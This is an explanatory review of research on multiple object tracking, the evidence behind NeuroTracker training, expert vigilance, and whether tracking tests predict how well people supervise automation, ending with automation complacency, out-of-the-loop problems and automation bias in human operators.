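Experienced players of action video games track better than other people, but this could be because good trackers enjoy these games. According to *Transfer of Learning between Hemifields in Multiple Object Tracking*, Green and Bavelier reported in 2006 that playing action games improved tracking in people with little or no experience of them. These people had not chosen to become gamers, so a preference for the games can't explain their improvement.

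In psychology, transfer is improvement on one task that results from practice on another. It is called near transfer when the two tasks are similar and far transfer when practice on a laboratory task improves something people do in ordinary life. The gain from video games falls between practice on the same task and far transfer, since action games also require players to keep up with several moving things at once. An employer training operators would need far transfer.

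The second experiment by Harris and colleagues tested for several kinds of improvement in the same people. They randomly assigned 36 students to a training group or a no-training group. The training group used NeuroTracker, a commercial tracking task, with 3D glasses and a large screen. In each trial, participants followed four of eight yellow balls for eight seconds. The balls went faster after a correct answer and slower after a mistake, so the task stayed difficult as people improved. The score was the speed at which a person could identify all four targets half the time.

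The students had five 20-minute sessions over about two weeks, for a total of 400 trials, or about 53 minutes of actual tracking. Before and after training, both groups also did a standard tracking task on a flat screen and a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In the memory test, they watched a square move around a grid and had to notice when it returned to where it had been two or three steps earlier. In one version, they also had to listen for repeated letters.

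The table gives the improvements in standard deviations. The Bayes factor in the last column measures how much better the results fit a real difference between the groups' gains than no difference. Harris and colleagues follow the convention that a value above 3 is evidence for a difference. A value below 1 means the results fit no difference better.

| Task | Gain with training | Gain without training | Bayes factor |
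|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTracker | 1.82 | 0.31 | 59 |
| Standard tracking task | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Working memory test | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

The training clearly made people better at NeuroTracker, but the evidence that it made them better at anything else is much weaker. For both of the other tasks, an ordinary significance test just reached the usual threshold (*p* = 0.04), while the Bayes factor gave no support for a difference. The untrained group also improved a little on these tasks, so the relevant comparison is whether the trained group improved by more. Harris and colleagues instead emphasise that only the trained group's improvement was significant.

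Harris and colleagues suggest that tracking expertise depends on working memory, because tracking and working memory both improved after training while people's eye movements did not change. Their first experiment also found no difference between team players and others in where they looked. These results are reasonable evidence that the gains did not come from a new way of looking, but weaker evidence for working memory, since two scores can rise together without one causing the other. The trained group also started with lower memory scores, though not significantly. The untrained group met the experimenters only twice, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect extra contact or the belief that training ought to help.

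According to the wider evidence summarized in *Cortical network modulations associated with prolonged training of the multiple object-tracking task*, novices can improve significantly after only three sessions, but the improvement seems to transfer to other tasks only to a limited extent.

### Claims for NeuroTracker

The company that sells NeuroTracker has claimed much more than this. In 2020, it said on its website that training would help people to "interpret body language more effectively" and "see more opportunities in any situation". The US military and professional teams in American football, basketball, ice hockey and English soccer have reportedly used it. Vater, Gray and Holcombe reviewed NeuroTracker and compared these claims with the research on tracking.

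The developers argue that training strengthens an ability only when it pushes that ability past its current limit. Vater, Gray and Holcombe ask which abilities the task could push that far, and find several of the claims doubtful:

- NeuroTracker should hardly train people to select relevant objects, because the targets turn red for two seconds and most people can pick out red balls easily.
- It may not overload memory. Each hemifield seems to have its own limit on tracking, but the limits on working memory are not specific to a hemifield. Some experiments do suggest that tracking uses spatial memory, so this claim could be partly right.
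- People can follow a few slow targets for at least ten minutes with little loss. Differences in tracking scores are therefore unlikely to reflect how long people can pay attention.
- The score may not measure how quickly the brain processes information, as the developers claim. It may depend instead on how well people cope with crowding or how fast they can switch attention between targets.

The third point matters most for operators, because someone could become excellent at eight-second trials and still stop paying attention forty minutes into a quiet shift.

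Some evidence favours NeuroTracker. Romeas, Guldner and Faubert reported in 2016 that soccer players made better passing decisions in games after training with a 3D tracking task. This would be far transfer, but Faubert's research centre promotes and sells the product, so independent replication matters more than usual. In a post about the review on the website of the Psychonomic Society, an organisation for experimental psychologists, its authors write that "the evidence does not support the majority of its proposed benefits". Few rigorous experiments have tested whether the training helps on the field, so the benefits are neither proven nor disproven.

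Until better studies appear, employers should assume that practising NeuroTracker makes operators better at NeuroTracker and perhaps at similar displays. Practice that resembles the job is a safer choice.

### Where experts look

Experts may do better at their own work without being able to follow many more objects, because they know which objects matter. *Expertise differences in air traffic control* (2012) compared expert controllers, people with intermediate experience and novices. The groups differed in their performance on air traffic control tasks and in their eye movements, but not in general spatial ability.

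Knowledge can reduce the amount of tracking a task requires, as when air traffic controllers use altitude to rule out collisions. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs, and a novice might try to judge whether each pair will collide. Two aircraft that stay at well-separated altitudes cannot collide, even if their paths cross on the screen. If the twelve are flying level and spread evenly over six altitudes, a controller who looks at altitude first has only six pairs to check, with no increase in tracking capacity. Aircraft that are climbing or descending need more attention than the rest because they can conflict with aircraft at other altitudes.

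*Using scanpaths as a learning method for a conflict detection task* (2014) tested whether novices could learn from experts' eye movements. The experimenters recorded the scanpaths (the routes the eyes take over the screen) of 25 professional controllers during a simulation in which some pairs of aircraft would come too close. They showed these scanpaths to 20 novices, told another 20 only to attend to altitude, and gave a third group of 20 no help.

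The novices who saw the scanpaths raised significantly fewer false alarms than those who had no help (*p* = 0.005). They also raised fewer than those who heard the instruction to watch altitude, but this difference could have been chance (*p* = 0.08). Their eye movements became more like the experts', and they said the scanpaths had helped. The instruction may therefore explain part of the benefit, and seeing where experts look may add to it.

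The significant improvement was in false alarms. Fewer false alarms are useful, since a controller who moves aircraft unnecessarily makes more work for everyone, but a miss is usually the more serious error when supervising an automated system. People can also reduce false alarms just by becoming more cautious about reporting a conflict, as the previous section explained. The experiment is still more encouraging for employers than the NeuroTracker results, because the novices improved on the kind of task that controllers do, but it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

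Familiarity with a particular scene also seems to matter. Mackenzie and colleagues describe an experiment by Memmert in which expert basketball players were more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the basketball video, perhaps because counting passes took less of their attention. *Applying the multiple object juggling task to measure the attention of athletes* describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which soccer players recognised scenes better than other people only when the scenes had the structure of real play.

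The same paper also describes a contrary result from Vu and colleagues, who found in 2022 that soccer players tracked better than non-players, but no better when objects moved like soccer players than when they moved almost at random. Knowledge of the game may therefore help people decide what to watch or recognise what is happening, without helping them follow objects that someone else has chosen. In a standard tracking trial, the experimenter chooses the objects, so the test leaves out much of what an expert can do.

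### Experts on a long watch

Lifeguards watch crowds for rare events that are easy to overlook. In *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, Sharpe and Smith (2024) had 108 working lifeguards watch a simulated swimming scene for an hour without a break. The 20 experienced lifeguards averaged 15 years of work, the 47 intermediate ones three and a half years, and the 41 novices five months.

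Thirty-two computer-controlled bathers swam on a large screen. Every five minutes, one sank over 30 seconds, then came back up and carried on swimming. The lifeguards had to click when they saw someone drowning. They did not know that there would be eleven drownings or that they would come at regular intervals.

Over the whole hour, the experienced lifeguards' detection rate was about 27 percentage points higher than the intermediate group's and 44 points higher than the novices'. The experienced lifeguards' detections first fell significantly below their starting level at the seventh drowning, 35 minutes in, compared with the second drowning, after ten minutes, for the intermediate group. Novices did badly from the beginning and detected none of the drownings from the sixth onwards, so they had little room to get worse.

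Experience therefore seems to delay the vigilance decrement without preventing it. Several features of the experiment make the size of the delay uncertain:

- The experimenters did not record false alarms. The experienced lifeguards may have been better at recognising drowning, more willing to click, or both.
- Everyone saw the same drownings in the same order, so a drop at one point could mean that this drowning was harder to see.
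- The experienced group was less than half the size of the intermediate group. A fall of a given size is harder to detect statistically in a smaller group, which could make the decline appear to start later.
- Many people leave lifeguarding after a short time. Those who stay for more than eight years may have been good at watching from the start.

Eye movements do little to explain the experienced lifeguards' advantage. All three groups looked at fewer places as time went on, but the experienced lifeguards kept up their rate until about 25 minutes. Their detections did not fall until ten minutes after that, so looking at fewer places does not lead directly to misses. Sharpe and Smith describe the experienced lifeguards' looks as longer than the novices', but the averages they report are shorter, at 2.5 seconds against 3.2, so it is hard to say how long a lifeguard should look at each swimmer.

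An older study of air traffic controllers, Thackray and Touchstone's *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task* (1982), found no such delay. It tested 16 instructors from the US Federal Aviation Administration's academy, who averaged more than ten years of field experience. The instructors did nearly the same task as the students in the previous section, watching 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours and pressing a button whenever an altitude went out of range. Thackray and Touchstone compared them with 16 students from a separate experiment.

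The controllers responded faster than the students throughout and missed 2 of 640 altitude errors, while the students missed at least 13. But both groups slowed down by a similar amount in the last half-hour. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that 90 minutes may be the longest that people can sustain attention evenly on this kind of task, whether or not they are experts. The study had only 16 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest difference in the rate of decline. The controllers also rated the task as more monotonous than the students did, which may have hurt their performance.

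The results may differ because the displays did. Altitude labels are easy to read, and an error stayed on the screen for up to a minute, so even students kept up their performance for an hour and a half. A sinking swimmer among 31 others is much harder to recognise. The previous section described evidence that detection falls faster when signals are weak, and the signal may be stronger for a lifeguard who has learned what drowning looks like. If so, experience delays the decline by making the event easier to see.

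Experience may do less to prevent lapses of attention. Thackray and Touchstone attributed the late slowing mainly to occasional lapses, and more than ten years of experience did not prevent it. If so, experience should help operators most with failures like ones they have seen before, and least when they have stopped paying attention altogether.

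## Does tracking ability predict how well a person supervises automation?

If training does little to improve tracking, an employer could hire people who already track well. Tracking ability varies enough to make this worth considering. *Cortical network modulations associated with prolonged training of the multiple object-tracking task* reports that Oksama and Hyönä found aviation recruits could follow anywhere from two to six objects. A few small studies have linked tracking scores to performance in simulated air traffic control and driving. These links justify more research but are too uncertain to base hiring on.

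### What a prediction study has to show

The basic evidence is a correlation between people's tracking scores and how well they later do the job. In a small sample, that correlation is very imprecise. For a correlation *r* among *n* people, the range of plausible values is roughly

tanh(artanh *r* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3)).

If a study of 44 people finds a correlation of 0.36, the true value could be anywhere from 0.07, which is useless for a selection test, to 0.59, which is excellent. Researchers need about 320 people to estimate a correlation of 0.3 to within 0.1.

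Even a precisely measured correlation between tracking and supervising automation may mostly reflect other abilities. *A critical systematic review of the Neurotracker perceptual-cognitive training tool* describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who gave about 250 people a tracking task and many other tests. Tracking scores correlated at 0.5 to 0.7 with visual search, counting items in a brief display, and visual short-term memory, but at only 0.27 with Raven's test, a standard measure of reasoning. Good trackers therefore tend to be good at quick visual tests in general. To show that tracking itself matters, researchers also have to measure working memory and general ability and check that the tracking score still improves the prediction.

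The supervision task also has to be realistic, with long watches and rare failures.

### Novices at a radar screen

Jarvis (2019), in *Multiple Object Tracking Ability, Working Memory Capacity and Individual Predictors*, tested 46 people in Australia, mostly young men and about two thirds from the military. They completed 60 trials of the NeuroTracker tracking test on a flat screen and were scored on the average speed at which they could track the objects. They also took two working memory tests. In the Corsi test, they repeated the order in which squares had lit up, and in the operation span test, they remembered letters while checking sums.

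Participants then spent 30 minutes controlling simulated airspace with 8 to 12 aircraft at a time. They accepted aircraft entering the sector, handed off those leaving it, and changed an aircraft's altitude if it was going to conflict with another. An aircraft flashed when it needed accepting or handing off, but no alert warned of a conflict in time to prevent it.

The table shows how much of the variation between people each set of predictors explained, as Jarvis added them one after another.

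| Measure | Age and video games | Plus tracking score | Plus both memory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept or hand off aircraft | 23% | 34% | 35% |
| Time to act on a conflict | 4% | 6% | 14% |
| Aircraft accepted and handed off | 6% | 45% | 54% |
| Conflicts detected | 8% | 55% | 67% |
| False alarms about conflicts | 4% | 19% | 20% |

The first two rows give ordinary percentages of variance, while the others use an approximation that isn't directly comparable. Jarvis concluded that the tracking score predicted four of the five measures, the Corsi test predicted two, and operation span predicted none.

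Some of these results are weaker than they look. Participants accepted and handed off an average of 92.7 aircraft out of 93, so the 45% in the third row is based on about 15 errors among 44 people. The tracking score helped predict how fast people responded to flashing aircraft, adding 11 percentage points, but once the memory tests were in the model, its contribution could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.06).

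Detecting conflicts is closer to what a supervisor does, but the statistics probably overstate the evidence that tracking predicts it. Judging by its fit statistics, the model treated each person's ten conflicts as independent events. If they were, the number detected would have had a standard deviation of about 1.1 among people with the same chance of success. The actual standard deviation was 2.4, so some people missed several conflicts for reasons that affected all of those conflicts. Ignoring this makes the model's predictors look more certain than they are. The simple correlation between tracking and conflicts detected was only 0.27, which could have been chance, while the correlation for the Corsi test was 0.38.

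In the final model, the Corsi test, a cheap memory test, was about as informative as the commercial tracking test. An improvement of one standard deviation on either test multiplies the odds of detecting a conflict by about 2.1. Each extra unit of tracking speed multiplies the odds by 6.2, compared with 2.2 for each extra square on the Corsi test, but the standard deviation was only 0.41 units for tracking speed and 0.94 squares for the Corsi test.

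No test reliably predicted how quickly people acted on a conflict once Jarvis combined the predictors. The study also didn't test general ability, so it can't show whether a tracking test adds anything to an ordinary aptitude test. The simulation had no automation that could fail, so it measured how well people control aircraft more than how well they supervise automation.

### Driving by hand

Tracking scores also predict some aspects of driving. *The Multiple Object Avoidance (MOA) task measures attention for action* (Mackenzie, Vernon and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies in which people who tracked poorly did worse on road tests and noticed fewer pedestrians in a simulator. Jarvis describes an experiment by Woods-Fry and colleagues in which 30 older drivers drove two simulated routes. Those with better NeuroTracker scores had fewer crashes and strayed from their lane less on one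 route but not the other.

In a tracking trial, people sit still and watch, whereas a driver has to steer while watching. In the Multiple Object Avoidance task, people also steer, using a mouse to keep a blue circle from touching red circles that bounce around the screen. The task starts with three red circles, and another appears every ten seconds. The score is the average survival time over eight attempts. In the experiment by Mackenzie and colleagues, the average score was about 28 seconds.

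Forty-two people with an average age of 23 did this task and drove three simulated routes. Survival time had a correlation with driving score of 0.50 on a busy urban route, 0.32 on a suburban road and 0.36 on a motorway. The researchers then controlled for driving experience and for the Useful Field of View test, which measures how quickly people take in a brief display. Adding survival time raised the variance explained from 18% to 27% on the urban route, but made no reliable difference on the other two. People with longer survival times also looked sooner at pedestrians who stepped into the road, but survival time did not reliably improve this prediction beyond driving experience and the Useful Field of View test.

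The score may also not be stable enough to judge individuals. Twenty-eight of the participants repeated the task six months later, and the correlation between their two scores was 0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that someone in the top half on one occasion is also in the top half on the other is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π,

which comes to 64%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some people may really have improved or declined in six months, but an employer would be hiring for longer than that.

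### Taking over from an automated car

Good tracking may help people drive without helping them take over from an automated system. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested this with 113 drivers aged 20 to 60 in a simulator. The drivers took nine tests of attention, coordination and thinking, including NeuroTracker, the avoidance task and the Corsi test. The tests, together with age and driving experience, gave 15 measures for each person.

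Each driver faced one emergency, after reading scrolling text on a side screen for about six minutes while the automated car followed another at 110 kilometres per hour. The car in front then moved left, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, and an alert told the driver to take over. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the alert. The text had stopped two seconds before the alert, so drivers had five seconds to notice that car. They could merge between the two cars, wait for both to pass or brake to a stop. Sixty-three drivers avoided a collision and 50 did not.

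Tracking speed did not differ reliably between the two groups. Schnebelen and colleagues then compared all 32,767 possible combinations of the 15 measures to see which best predicted success. Two combinations tied on their main criterion. Neither included the avoidance score, and they differed only in whether they included the tracking score. The one with tracking misclassified 36 drivers and the one without it misclassified 33, so the researchers chose the simpler model.

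In the chosen model, spatial working memory on the Corsi test was the strongest predictor of success. Being better at following a moving ball with a mouse and driving more miles a year also predicted success. Drivers who were better at ignoring distractions and stopping a planned response were more likely to crash, perhaps because they focused too much on the reading.

This model classified 71% of the drivers correctly, compared with the 56% it would have got right by predicting that everyone would succeed. The true advantage may be smaller, because the researchers picked the best of thousands of models using the same drivers. They checked the result by shuffling the data 10,000 times, but only for the five measures they had already chosen, so the check doesn't account for their search through the other models. The difference in Corsi scores between the two groups would no longer be statistically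 significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The experiment's finding of no link with tracking is uncertain too. With groups of this size, it had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for good trackers. But there is good reason to expect a weak link. Schnebelen and colleagues point out that people begin a tracking trial knowing where all the objects are and only have to keep up with them. A driver who looks up from a screen has to find out what is there almost from scratch. Drivers who avoided a collision could recall more about the surrounding cars afterwards, which fits this explanation.

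### Tracking and detecting on a naval radar

Radar operators on warships have to follow hostile contacts while watching for enemy interference with the radar. Fox, Stephenson and colleagues built a simplified version of this job, based on the US Navy's Aegis combat system, for *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*. In the tracking task, 29 people followed two, four or six red circles and pressed buttons to show which quarters of the screen contained them. In the detection task, they pressed a foot pedal when one of the circles vanished, which happened for one to four seconds in every half-minute. Some displays also contained hundreds of pink and magenta shapes that represented friendly craft.

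People detected 96.5% of the disappearances and reappearances with two hostile circles, but 78.3% with six. They took 1.08 seconds on average to respond to these events when they did the tracking and detection tasks together, compared with 0.70 seconds when they did the detection task alone. Their accuracy hardly changed. Tracking suffered less from doing both tasks, and participants said they had watched groups of circles instead of checking each one. An operator who is busy tracking may therefore be slower to notice that something has disappeared.

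Everyone did the tracking task in the first session, the detection task in the second and both in the third, so practice could have hidden some of the drop in performance from doing both at once. The red circles differed in colour and size from everything else, so people could find one again after losing it, which they cannot do in standard tracking.

The larger problem for choosing operators is that Fox and colleagues measured how task difficulty affected people, but did not report whether the best trackers were also the best at detection. Adding targets can make everyone worse at detection even if individual tracking ability is unrelated to it.

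### Using a tracking test to choose operators

A weak correlation can still be useful to an employer with many applicants. Suppose tracking scores correlated at 0.3 with skill at supervising. By the formula above, 60% of applicants in the top half on tracking would be better than average at the job, compared with 40% of those in the bottom half. The test would still often be wrong about individuals.

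Some other tests that could fill the same role have better evidence behind them. Coyne et al. report that tests of attention control, the ability to stay focused on a goal despite distractions, predict the grades of US Navy students learning air traffic control. Mashburn et al. (2024) gave 474 young adults three-minute tests of attention control and compared them with established selection tests as predictors of performance on simulated work that required monitoring several tasks at once. That sample is about ten times the size of Jarvis's, and the Navy students were training for a real job. Researchers would need to test tracking on a similar scale, and against these alternatives, before recommending it.

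Jarvis used NeuroTracker, a commercial test of tracking speed, as did Schnebelen and colleagues. Tracking speed hardly matters on a radar display, so any link between the test and air traffic control probably reflects something more general, such as attention or effort. Jarvis's volunteers were unpaid, and those who tried harder may have done better on every task.

None of these studies relates tracking scores to how well people detect failures over hours of supervision, which is the most important gap. The longest continuous task was Jarvis's half-hour simulation, with a conflict every three minutes on average. The automated drive lasted under ten minutes and ended in an alert, so the drivers never had to notice a failure without a warning.

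Such a study would be difficult because failures are rare, and a few failures give only a rough estimate of how well a person detects them. Suppose that operators catch 70% of failures on average, and that their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If each operator sees only two failures, chance produces about 80% of the variation in their scores. A true correlation of 0.4 between tracking and detection would then appear as about 0.18, and researchers would need about 250 people to have a good chance of finding it. With ten failures each, it would appear as about 0.3, and 90 people would be enough.

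But more frequent failures also change the task, since people in the experiment with moving dots got worse only when failures were rare. Researchers would do better to keep failures rare and follow the same operators over many shifts, pooling the results. An employer that already inserts simulated faults into its operators' work could do this cheaply by giving each new recruit a tracking test and comparing the scores with how many faults each recruit detects over a year.

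## Why do people miss failures in machines that usually work?

Operators often miss a machine's failures because they have stopped checking it, even when they could easily keep up with everything on the screen. Researchers use the term automation complacency for checking an automated system less than its failures require, typically when it has been reliable. Operators who do notice a failure may still respond slowly because they have lost track of what the system was doing.

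### What automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's remaining work is usually to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. Experienced operators change a plant's output smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators make it swing above and below the target. Operators who ran a plant well by hand but have since spent years watching it run automatically may have become inexperienced again. They also take over only when something is wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill.

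Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in within seconds has no time for this.

Bainbridge relied on Mackworth's experiments to argue that people cannot watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Keeping a log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without taking them in. The automatic system may also compensate for a growing fault, which hides it until it is too large to control. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they happen.

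Bainbridge overstated the limits on people's ability to monitor machines. The students in Thackray's two-hour radar simulation missed hardly any malfunctions, because each one stayed on the screen for a while. But they had no other work, and they knew the computer would not catch the malfunctions. Most operators have other work and use a machine that usually catches the problem.

### Gauges that usually correct themselves

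Psychologists have studied complacency mainly with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program that imitates some of a pilot's work. Arnegard (1991), in *Operator Strategies Under Varying Conditions of Workload*, describes an early version. Several tasks share one screen:

- In the monitoring task, people watch two warning lights and four gauges. Each gauge has a pointer that wobbles around the middle of its scale, and people press a key when the pointer starts to wobble around some other point.
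- In the tracking task, which has nothing to do with multiple object tracking, they steer a single drifting target back to the centre of a window.
- In the fuel task, they switch pumps on and off to hold two tanks at 2,500 gallons each while the tanks drain at 800 gallons a minute.
- In the radio task, they listen for messages addressed to their own aircraft, ignore the others, and change frequencies as instructed.

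Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used this battery to study how people supervise imperfect automation. Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand in four 30-minute sessions while a computer watched the gauges. The computer missed some malfunctions, which people had to catch themselves. For some participants it caught the same proportion throughout, and for others the proportion alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were much worse than those in the alternating group at catching the malfunctions the computer missed. When the gauges were their only task, people caught nearly all of these malfunctions, whether the computer's reliability was constant or alternating.

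*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment of the same design with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the computer caught either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%) of them. When it caught one, a red light came on and the gauge returned to normal within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to press a key before the gauge reset itself.

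When the computer's reliability varied, people were soon catching more than 80% of the failures it missed. When its reliability was constant, their detection rate stayed low through all ten blocks with the automation on. The experimenters switched the automation off without warning for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group. The two groups had performed about equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand, and they were equally fast at detecting the failures they did catch.

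The detection rates suggest how often people looked at the gauges. If a failure lasts ten seconds and a person glances every *T* seconds, where *T* is more than ten, the chance of a glance during the failure is 10/*T*. Someone who catches 80% of failures could be glancing every 12.5 seconds, and someone who catches a third, every 30 seconds. The real intervals were probably shorter, because the pointers wobbled all the time and a single glance might not show that one had shifted.

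Parasuraman and colleagues had expected people to form a fixed idea early on of a machine whose reliability stayed constant, and then stop questioning it. The results fit this explanation, but the instructions may have contributed to the effect. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the computer would watch the gauges, although they also said it was not completely reliable. Participants who looked at the gauges less often were therefore partly doing as they were told. The instructions can't explain the difference between the groups, since both heard the same ones, but they could explain why the constant-reliability group started low.

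As long as the computer's reliability stayed constant, people did not do clearly better when it missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes than when it missed two. This is surprising, but each subgroup probably had only about six people, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

### Missed failures hide themselves

Complacency may be hard to unlearn because people don't find out about the failures they miss. In these experiments, a gauge that nobody corrected went back to normal after ten seconds. Suppose a person notices every red light but catches only a third of the computer's failures. If the computer actually catches 14 of 16 malfunctions, the person sees 14 successes and, on average, two thirds of one failure, so the computer seems about 95% reliable. If it catches 9 of 16, the person sees 9 successes and an average of 2.3 failures, so it seems about 79% reliable. The less the person looks,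 the more reliable the computer seems, which is a reason to look even less.

Outside the laboratory, too, people often don't find out that they missed a failure. If a car drifts towards the edge of its lane and recovers while the driver is reading a message, the car has failed, but the driver will remember an uneventful trip.

Failures were also far more common in these experiments than in most jobs, so in 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman ran a version in which the automation failed only once, either early or late in a half-hour session. People were less likely to catch the failure if it came late or if they had other tasks. The drop from early to late resembles the vigilance decrement, but critics of laboratory vigilance tasks might not have expected it on such a busy display.

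This design is more realistic, but each participant produces only one hit or one miss. If 10 of 20 people catch the failure, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The result is therefore good evidence that people often miss a first failure, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often.

### Is it sensible to look away?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that much of what researchers call complacency is sensible behaviour. Nobody can look everywhere at once, so a good operator looks most often at whatever is most likely to go wrong. Someone who does this perfectly will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when a gauge fails, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that he or she looked less often. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an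 article about safety investigations, quotes their objection that the word blames the operator for failing to detect signals.

A small calculation shows how far this argument can go. Suppose that a machine fails *λ* times a second on average, that each failure is visible for *w* seconds, and that the operator glances at it *s* times a second at random moments. The chance of missing a failure is then e^(−*ws*). If each glance costs *c*, because it takes attention from other work, and each missed failure costs *L*, the total cost per second is

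*cs* + *λL* × e^(−*ws*).

This is lowest when

*s* = (1/*w*) × ln(*λwL*/*c*),

or when the operator never looks at all, if *λwL* is less than *c*. The table assumes that a failure is visible for ten seconds and that missing one is 100 times as bad as the cost of a glance.

| Failures | Best average time between glances | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in ten minutes | 4 seconds | 91% |
| 2 in ten minutes | 8 seconds | 70% |
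| 1 in ten minutes | 20 seconds | 40% |
| 1 in twenty minutes | Never look | None |

An ideal operator would thus miss most failures of a fairly reliable machine and ignore a very reliable one. But this depends on how bad a miss is. If a machine fails for ten seconds once in a working year of 2,000 hours, looking at it is worthwhile only when the harm from a miss is more than 720,000 times as great as the effort of a glance. That ratio would be absurd for a gauge in a laboratory game but not for an airliner or a car.

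The ideal way to monitor automation depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* found that the best strategy for the battery of flight tasks was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation watched less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

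Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied to the critics in a 2010 review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They treat complacency more as a problem of attention than as a fault of character. In their account, it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, which would explain why people did so well when the gauges were their only task. They report that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Eye-tracking studies support their account. In a 2005 simulation by Metzger and Parasuraman, air traffic controllers who missed a conflict that their software had also missed had looked at the radar less.

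The experiment with 24 adults is stronger evidence against the claim that looking away is sensible. The constant-reliability group neglected the gauges but steered and managed fuel no better than the other group, which caught most of the failures. Neglecting the gauges therefore seems to have gained them nothing, although the groups were too small to rule out a slight gain, and people may have saved effort that these scores do not measure.

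Moray and Inagaki are right that a missed failure does not by itself show that an operator was complacent. Still, people as a group do check a machine less than they could when it behaves consistently, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue.

The same review also covers automation bias, in which people rely on a decision aid's advice instead of working things out themselves. They may fail to take a needed action because the aid did not prompt it, or take a wrong one because the aid recommended it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent this bias and that it affects teams as well as individuals. If two operators trust the same machine, the second therefore adds less protection than one might expect.

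### Rare things are easier to miss

People also miss rare things when they are looking straight at the display. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task like screening luggage, in which people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The pictures were no harder to search, but people gave up sooner when tools were rare.

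Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and the tendency to miss rare targets more often largely disappeared. When later researchers tried this with harder searches, the tendency remained, so slips probably explain a larger share of the misses in easy searches than in hard ones.

The effect also appears among professionals doing their own work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms with known diagnoses to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers. Some of this difference must reflect a reasonable reluctance to call back healthy patients, as in the earlier calculation about caution and rare signals.

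Rarity and complacency are separate problems that usually occur together. In the task battery, people whose computer failed seven times in ten minutes still caught few of its failures, so failures don't have to be rare for people to neglect a machine. In luggage screening, people miss rare items even though they have no automated system to rely on. An operator supervising a reliable system looks at it less often and is more likely to conclude that nothing is wrong when they do look.

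### Out of the loop

Researchers say operators are "out of the loop" when they have lost track of what an automated system is doing and are slow to take over. An alarm gets operators to notice a failure, but they can still be out of the loop.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how well people made car navigation decisions after a simulated expert system stopped working. Before it failed, the system had given them anything from no help to a complete decision. People took longer to decide on their own if the system had been making the decisions than if they had worked without it, and they took longest after full automation. They also understood the situation less well. Performance suffered less when the system had left people part of the decision. Endsley and Kiris attributed most of the problem to the change from working out an answer to watching one appear.

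Their participants lost understanding of the situation within a single session, which is faster than the skill loss that worried Bainbridge. Monthly simulator practice would not prevent this loss of understanding.

Short periods of automation may do little harm. In another experiment reported by Parasuraman and colleagues in 1992, the computer took over one task for ten minutes and then handed it back. People performed no worse afterwards than they had before, or than others who had never had automation. They had not followed the computer's work closely, though. When asked later about its small errors, they reported half of those in steering and a quarter of those in fuel management. The performance scores were also averages over ten minutes, so they could hide poor performance in the first half-minute, which matters most in an emergency.

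### More help, worse recovery

Human factors researchers use "degree of automation" to describe how much of a job a machine does. Software might show an air traffic controller where the aircraft are, predict which of them will conflict, recommend an instruction, or send the instruction itself. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to study the effects of increasing the degree of automation. People with more automation performed better while it worked and, less consistently, found the work easier. When it failed, they performed worse, and they were less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely where automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

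This doesn't necessarily mean that designers should automate less. Let *q* be the proportion of uses in which the automation fails, *g* the gain from extra automation when it works, and *l* the extra loss when it fails. The extra automation is worthwhile whenever *q* is less than *g*/(*g* + *l*). If the loss is 100 times the gain, it is worthwhile as long as fewer than one in 101 uses fail. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses easily meets that standard, so a company can be right to install it even though the rare failures will do more harm.

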